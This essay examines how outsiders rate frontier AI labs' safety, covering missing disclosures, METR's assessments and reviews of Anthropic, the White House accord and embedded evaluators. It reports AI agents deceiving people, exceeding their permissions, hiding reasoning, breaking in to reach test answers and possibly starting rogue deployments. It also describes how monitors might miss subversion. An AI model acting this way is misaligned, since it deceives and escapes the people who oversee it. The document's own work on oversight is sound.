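Raters have roughly five options when a company has published nothing about an indicator. They can score it zero, drop it for that company, ask the company, let expert reviewers decide what to assume, or report the range of scores the company might deserve.

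Suppose there are ten equally important indicators, each scored from 0 to 1. Lab A discloses enough to score eight of them and averages 0.6. Lab B discloses enough for only four but averages 0.9.

| Treatment of the missing indicators | Lab A | Lab B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as zero | 0.48 | 0.36 | A |
| Drop them | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Reviewer assumes 0.1 for each | 0.50 | 0.42 | A |
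| Reviewer assumes 0.5 for each | 0.58 | 0.66 | B |
| Report the full range | 0.48–0.68 | 0.36–0.96 | Unknown |

Counting silence as zero favours labs that publish more and gives labs a reason to publish anything that would earn even partial credit. But a lab that admits it has no control in place gets the same zero as a lab that says nothing, so the rule gives labs no reason to admit this.

Dropping the missing indicators does more harm, because it rewards labs for hiding their worst results. If lab A stopped disclosing two indicators on which it scored 0.2 each, its average would rise from 0.60 to 0.73 without any change in its safety. Dropping an indicator is reasonable only when it does not apply to a company, as with Palantir.

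Raters can fill gaps by asking the company. If lab B answered questions about three of its six missing indicators and scored 0.2 on each, its possible range would shrink from 0.36–0.96 to 0.42–0.72. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of the companies asked were now interested in taking part, up from almost none. But companies choose whether to answer, and a rater usually cannot check what they write. Publishing the answers helps a little, because employees who know an answer is wrong can object.

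Expert reviewers can use knowledge that no formula contains, such as which practices labs commonly have but seldom mention, but they can also disagree widely. In the example, a reviewer who assumes more than 0.3 for each missing indicator will rank lab B first, and one who assumes less will rank lab A first. If one reviewer assumes 0.1 and another 0.5, both labs average 0.54, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that the reviewers ranked them in opposite orders.

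The choice of reviewers matters most where there is the least evidence. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Such a panel might assume worse things about a missing answer than a panel of engineers from the labs would. Publishing each reviewer's grades, anonymously if necessary, would let readers see how much the result depends on such assumptions.

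A range is the most honest way to present missing information, but probably the least popular, because it often produces no winner. It would still be useful in the AI Safety Index. Suppose the institute added weight security as a seventh domain of equal importance and, having no information about it, allowed for any grade from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic's overall score would lie between 2.28 and 2.89, OpenAI's between 1.95 and 2.57, and Google DeepMind's between 1.72 and 2.34. Any of the three could come first, so their published order does not show which company would be safest if weight security counted as much as the other domains.

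However, a range can make raters seem more uncertain than they are. Lab B would reach 0.96 only if it deserved a perfect score on everything it chose not to discuss, which is hard to believe.

### When silence is bad news

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed how buyers should interpret silence from sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. They found that buyers should treat such silence as a sign of low quality, and that sellers who expect this will disclose what they know.

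Suppose three labs have security worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and customers know these values but not which lab has which. If all three labs stay silent, customers will expect 0.6 from each. The best lab therefore gains by proving that its security is worth 0.9. Customers then expect 0.45 from each of the other two, which gives the lab at 0.6 a reason to prove its value too. Only the worst lab stays silent, and customers correctly infer that its security is worth 0.3. Economists call this process unravelling.

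Counting silence as zero relies on similar reasoning, but the reasoning fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose that labs' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that publishing costs a lab *c*, measured in the same units. The cost might be the help that a description of the defences would give to thieves. If every lab below some level *t* stays silent, the silent labs are worth *t*/2 on average. A lab exactly at level *t* gains nothing either way, so

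*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If publication is free, *t* is zero and even mediocre labs publish. If it costs 0.3, every lab below 0.6 stays silent, including many better than average. If it costs 0.5 or more, no lab publishes, and raters learn nothing about any lab from its silence.

Unravelling depends on other conditions that can also fail. A lab cannot disclose what it does not know, as with Anthropic's undiscovered break-ins. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers could prove their claims, but outsiders usually have to take a lab's word. The audience must also notice what is missing, and a casual reader of safety frameworks may not.

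For a single control, such as the two-person rule, the calculation is simpler. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab has the control or lacks it, and that labs without it never claim to have it. If labs that do have it publish the fact with probability *p*, then after hearing nothing the observer should believe that the control exists with probability

(1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*).

Suppose an observer is 50 per cent confident that a lab follows a practice. If labs that follow it publish it 30 per cent of the time, silence lowers that confidence to 41 per cent. If they publish it 90 per cent of the time, silence lowers it to 9 per cent. Giving a silent lab no credit makes sense as an estimate of its practice only when labs that follow the practice almost always publish it.

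The formula treats a published claim as proof because it assumes that official reports are truthful, so labs without the control never claim to have it. If 10 per cent of those labs do claim it, perhaps because the person writing the report does not know about an exception, and *p* is 30 per cent, a published claim raises the observer's confidence only to 75 per cent, and silence lowers it to 44 per cent. Raters who want to give confirmed claims more credit could use a measure such as the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

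### Security details and whistleblowing policies

A lab's silence about the details of its defences deserves little weight. Even a careful lab would almost certainly refuse to publish the volume of traffic that triggers an alarm, for the same reasons that favour keeping defences secret in general, so a refusal hardly changes the odds that the lab is careful.

A lab gives up much less by revealing only that a control exists, but labs often do not reveal even that. Apart from Palantir's default marks, Anthropic was the only company that earned Wang and colleagues' point for an insider threat programme. Suppose that 12 of the 15 companies other than Palantir, including Anthropic, actually had one. Then 11 of the 14 silent companies would have had a programme. An observer who began 80 per cent confident that each company had one should still be 79 per cent confident about each silent company,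 while a rater who counted silence as zero would score all 14 as if they had no programme. If only three of the 15 had one, the zeros would be mostly right. The study cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

Raters can make silence more informative by asking questions that a well-run lab could safely answer. For example, they could ask whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights in the past year, at which RAND level, and whether the attempt failed. If several labs answered, another lab's refusal would start to look bad. If raters instead ask for a full description of the defences, good and bad labs alike can refuse on the grounds that answering would be unsafe.

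Whistleblowing policies are close to the opposite case, because a thief gains nothing from reading how an employee can report a danger. A company may worry that staff will quote the policy in a lawsuit, but that possibility gives employees a reason to want it public. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their policies by June 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind had given details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Every company received 16 survey questions on the subject, so a company with a decent policy could easily get credit for it. Silence from a large American company should therefore lower an observer's confidence a good deal, probably more than in the 30 per cent case.

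The same inference is less reliable for the Chinese companies. The institute explains that voluntary public commitments are common among American companies, while Chinese companies respond more to national rules, official standards and even draft regulations. If a Chinese company with good internal procedures is less likely to publish them, its silence is weaker evidence that it lacks them. For this reason, the institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, and considering those rules is a sensible use of the reviewers' discretion.

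A published policy still leaves the more important questions unanswered. The institute found that companies' policies were weakest on what happens after someone makes a report, and that even the leaders scored at or near zero on investigation standards and quality checks. A company with a good policy may also treat its critics badly. Reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

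Reviewers disagreed about companies with no known record. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any whistleblowers or retaliation there. All three failed the governance domain. Alibaba Cloud got a slightly better grade, a D-. The institute had found a documented case of retaliation there against an employee who reported a sexual assault. Other indicators may explain the difference, but readers cannot check because the institute does not publish the individual grades.

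An absence of complaints may also reflect contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade former staff even to mention them.

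## What assessors with inside access have established

Raters have to guess at what a lab doesn't publish, but an assessor with inside access can ask to see it. Anyone who uses the assessor's findings needs to know how much the assessor saw directly and where it relied on the lab's statements.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell a light check from a thorough one. At each higher level, the auditor has access to more information and relies on fewer assumptions.

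| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | Much of what the lab says | Whether that system has certain properties |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as well as its models | Less of what the lab says | How serious the risks are across the company |
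| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Little, except that the lab is not mounting a serious deception | Whether the lab's main claims hold, if it is honest |
| AAL-4 | Enough to look for deception too | Almost nothing important | That the lab has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Depending on the level, access could extend to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To check the two-person rule for copying model weights, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the lab's description and ask questions about it. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare some of the logs with what engineers say in private. An auditor at AAL-3 would look for every route to the weights, including any the lab had not mentioned, and an auditor at AAL-4 would also have to establish that nobody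 had forged the logs.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the time. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and called for research and early trials to make them feasible. Because labs change their models and software so often, they also wanted auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

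Auditors may also find few definite claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Labs seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor could read every log a lab keeps and still not know whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is safe or because its training taught it to pass them.

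### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It had access to their best internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts it could disclose, and published its findings on 19 May. Because it was assessing companies rather than particular models, it did not have to wait for a model release.

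METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they would have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

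To assess motive, METR studied incidents from system cards, incidents that companies reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain lasting power.

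METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. METR expected these limits to weaken considerably within months as models improved.

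The Hugging Face break-in that summer is fairly consistent with this account. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions for weeks, but they did so to get answers to a test, not to gain lasting power. The company could deactivate the model behind the attack once it understood what had happened.

METR's access was limited because companies can report only the incidents they have noticed. Anthropic, for example, could not have told METR about the January break-in by one of its models, because it did not discover the break-in until August.

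### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The lack of an approval right was an improvement on METR's GPT-5 report, which OpenAI's lawyers had to approve. Still, METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

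Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to tell readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. It reported none beyond those noted in the text, but some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore know that METR stands by its conclusions, but not how much stronger or more vivid the evidence was before redaction.

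METR was also slower to contest redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims partly because an assessor should not publish accusations it can't support. But it also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator cannot use the report to tell whether one of the four was much worse than the others.

METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free use of their models. Money therefore probably has less influence on its assessments, but a lab can still punish an unwelcome report by refusing access next time.

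Companies also take a risk when they let an assessor in. METR's *Updates* include an August 2026 notice about two security incidents at METR. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents make it easier to understand why a lab would be reluctant to share its most valuable secrets.

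### How silent exit biases the results

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. If it left, METR would not announce that the company had taken part. A company could therefore read METR's private findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 40 would receive a bad private report. Half of those leave, and so do 3 of the other 60 because they are short of staff. Of the 77 that remain, 20 have bad reports, so readers find serious problems at 26 per cent of the remaining labs, when the true figure for all 100 is 40 per cent.

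Readers also lose the information that an announced departure would have given them. In this example, 20 of the 23 labs that left had bad reports, so a reader who learned that a particular lab had withdrawn could reasonably be 87 per cent confident that its report was bad. When departures are silent, readers can't distinguish that lab from one that METR never approached.

The bias may not have affected both halves of METR's conclusion equally. A company that wanted only good news is unlikely to have stayed in the pilot after the finding that its agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, so that finding is more convincing because companies stayed despite it. The reassuring half deserves more caution, because another company whose agents could make a rogue deployment hard to shut down would have had the strongest reason to leave before publication. There is no public sign that any company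 did, but under the pilot's terms a departure would not have been visible to the public.

METR had a decent reason to let companies leave quietly. Nobody had tried a process quite like this, companies might otherwise have refused to join, and a biased view of four companies is better than none. Now that companies know what to expect, an assessor could allow quiet exits only until it shows them its findings. A company could still leave quietly for practical reasons, but not because it disliked the findings.

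METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By 5 December it had not published a second report covering several companies. It had completed one further exercise, from August to October, but only at Anthropic.

### Questions that changed Anthropic's answers

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR built its own case about the risks. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it also published five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic made its own case. Reviewing a company's case takes less work than building one, but the company decides which dangers to discuss and which arguments to offer.

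The first review led Anthropic to discover that it had been wrong about its own training. The company had drafted a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 causing a catastrophe by sabotaging its own or anyone else's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Some of these were about whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought, because such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

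Anthropic first told METR that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake came from an internal misunderstanding, and there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead METR. A rater who had asked the same question in a survey would probably have received the first answer and published it.

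METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that adjusts computing power for better algorithms. These estimates helped to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models.

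METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too sure that it would notice bad intentions, because Opus 4 might have learned to conceal them without ever reasoning about it in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with at least 11 of the original 23, mainly by improving the report.

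The second review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, including five passages withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the evidence generally clear.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review, published in May 2026, found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

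METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 respondents could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 per cent, which would be alarming. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether stricter safeguards were necessary, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

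Five of the sixteen participants initially gave a more worrying answer than the rest. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants thought the threshold unlikely to be met and one had not said. METR pointed this out and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

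What METR learned through its access weakened Anthropic's argument, but METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the company. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. An assessor would not have evidence from public use for a model that was never released.

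Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. It had the same power over a review of the section on misalignment in its August 2026 report, meaning the risk of models pursuing aims that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. METR had agreed to those terms before it gained the employee-like access announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

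### How much faster Anthropic's research became

METR had much more access in its exercise from August to October 2026 on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, forecasts and interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the company could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

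Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

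Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could explain the recent gains as a single jump. Including the unreleased models in the analysis made a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR also learned when one unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place that model on the same timeline as the public ones.

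METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. On the simplest reading, AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.8. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had substantially sped up its research, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered this more likely too high than too low, and thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company's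 own analysts were.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

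Anthropic's reason is serious, particularly for people who worry that AI is already advancing too quickly. But readers are left relying on METR's judgement, and METR itself regretted this. The AI Assurance Levels grade how much an auditor can know, but a reader may be able to check very little of it. In the four-company pilot, METR received less detail about any one company's research, but it could report that no undisclosed redaction had been important to its conclusions.

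On the same day, 5 November, METR published its fifth review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers that section of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a separate comment that Mowshowitz quotes, reading METR's assessment as a sign that Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

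### Whether labs act on the findings

An assessor's findings can be correct without changing what a company does. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that companies respond to evaluations. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

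The researchers kept 211 findings that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding.

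They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The study found no documented response to 86 per cent of the warnings, but this does not show that companies ignored them. A lab that quietly repaired a weakness, or announced the repair without crediting the people who found it, would count as not having responded. A lab may also have good reason not to disclose a new safeguard, because attackers would like to study it. If the 25 documented responses were genuine, the true share of findings that led to a proportionate response could be anywhere from 14 to 100 per cent. The upper end is hard to believe, but public documents cannot rule it out.

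METR's reviews suggest that the public record is so thin partly because only people with inside access can see how a safeguard has changed. Anthropic responded to several of METR's criticisms, but the responses that readers can trace are mostly corrections to documents, such as the passages on training pressure, where they can compare the old and new versions.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those industries. An evaluator could start more simply by returning to each serious finding after six months, asking to see what the lab had changed, and publishing a list of the findings for which the lab could show no changes.

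## Embedded evaluators and the auditors promised to the White House

METR uncovered Anthropic's mistake about its own training by asking the right question. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab for a period with access close to an employee's, might notice such a mistake without knowing in advance what to ask.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise for his company on 12 September, in what Mowshowitz describes as a response to Anthropic. Later that month both companies and four others signed an accord at the White House, promising to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

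### Why evaluators wanted to work inside labs

Until recently, evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats the objections that such tests come too late to catch dangers from internal use and that models may recognise when they are being tested. It also points out that many dangers depend as much on the lab's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the lab's monitors cover every use.

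Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this conclusion. But OpenAI's own measurements also support the conclusion, since attacks could become far rarer when a model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

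Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and using them, and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

At OpenAI, for example, one team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and managers dealt with the crash in July. An evaluator who had talked to both groups might have connected the two events before the agents reached Hugging Face.

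Labs may worry that visiting evaluators will leak secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. An evaluator who reads sensitive files on a lab's own machines does not need to take copies away.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, announced the accord on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Johnson called the commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

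The accord set out four commitments without dates. On 3 December the White House published the deadlines the companies had agreed to, which Stan lists.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
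| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee to review compliance | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors do not have to finish by any particular date. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, spend the next year arguing about access, and still meet every deadline. If the board committee meets on schedule, it may have only a month of the auditor's work to discuss.

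The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise to hire an external auditor through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm for three weeks to review documents the company selected, while the other might let specialists search its training records for a year.

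Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about who may do this work, but her objection is sound. She also points out that a firm might be asked to judge controls it had helped to design, and that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review.

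Existing and proposed laws are stricter on some of these points. Illinois will forbid auditors and labs from having financial interests in each other, and under the FRONTIER Act a federal official would license verifiers.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to provoke bad behaviour from models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

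On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and that the company may require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. These terms are compatible because METR could publish a conclusion while Anthropic removed some of the evidence for it. This had already happened in METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

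OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
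- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares the main terms at the two companies.

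| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR: risk assessments. Accenture: models, alignment and safeguards | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, divided among four evaluators |
| Duration | METR's access had begun by 15 October. The investment with Accenture runs over five years | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Access | METR: employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring data, depending on the task |
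| Payment | METR takes none for its risk assessments. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work | Transluce takes none. OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Control over findings | No veto over METR's conclusions, but Anthropic may require some redactions | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits | METR publicly criticised Anthropic's redactions in a separate exercise that ended in October | Apollo may explain its conditions and limits. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused |

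The most troubling restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, including its raw chain of thought, but is allowed to publish results only on released models. The published results would therefore be the same whether the internal model behaved perfectly or routinely deceived its users.

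The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This fixes one weakness in the committee's oversight, which otherwise depends largely on what OpenAI tells it. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee.

OpenAI has named its four evaluators and Anthropic has named three, so people will notice if one of them never reports. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, a company could leave without the public knowing that it had taken part.

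### Apollo's pilot

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would look for "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's description of the pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, turns this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

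1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo needs the fourth claim to interpret its evidence on the third. Suppose that a monitor detects only one in five attempts at subversion, and that a model makes five attempts. If detections are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A clean record would then be weak evidence of good behaviour. METR also warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that labs should protect the tools that record models' actions, treating them as critical security infrastructure.

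Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo may also disclose the refusal.

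Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency". They let readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look, though readers still can't see the missing evidence. A rater usually can't tell this from an ordinary system card.

In early December, Apollo publicly criticised the access OpenAI had given it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

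The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages, so it may have meant to start with training and widen Apollo's access later. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. That list is hard to reconcile with an assessment of one part of one model's training.

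If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could at best answer part of the first question. It would have no basis for saying whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. It could still refute a claim with a single clear counterexample, but confirming that something never happens takes much wider access.

Chen's complaint is partly fair, because negotiating is harder when one side does it in public. But Apollo had agreed to the pilot on the understanding that it could explain the pilot's limits. If Apollo had waited until its final report, it might have lost most of the four months, and readers would have learned of the limits too late for anyone to press OpenAI to widen access.

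### How OpenAI's access compares with an employee's

Transluce wrote that its access during its pilot was "not comparable" to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said even before the December dispute that the terms of its own pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mowshowitz makes the same objection but welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and started it voluntarily. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. An ordinary outside assessment could satisfy the accord without giving anyone the access an employee has.

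Sydney Von Arx, who helped discover the OpenAI agents' posts on the German wiki and founded the safety research group Nightingale, made more specific criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four evaluators really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

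OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation. Three safety researchers were also dismissed that autumn, including METR's contact on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

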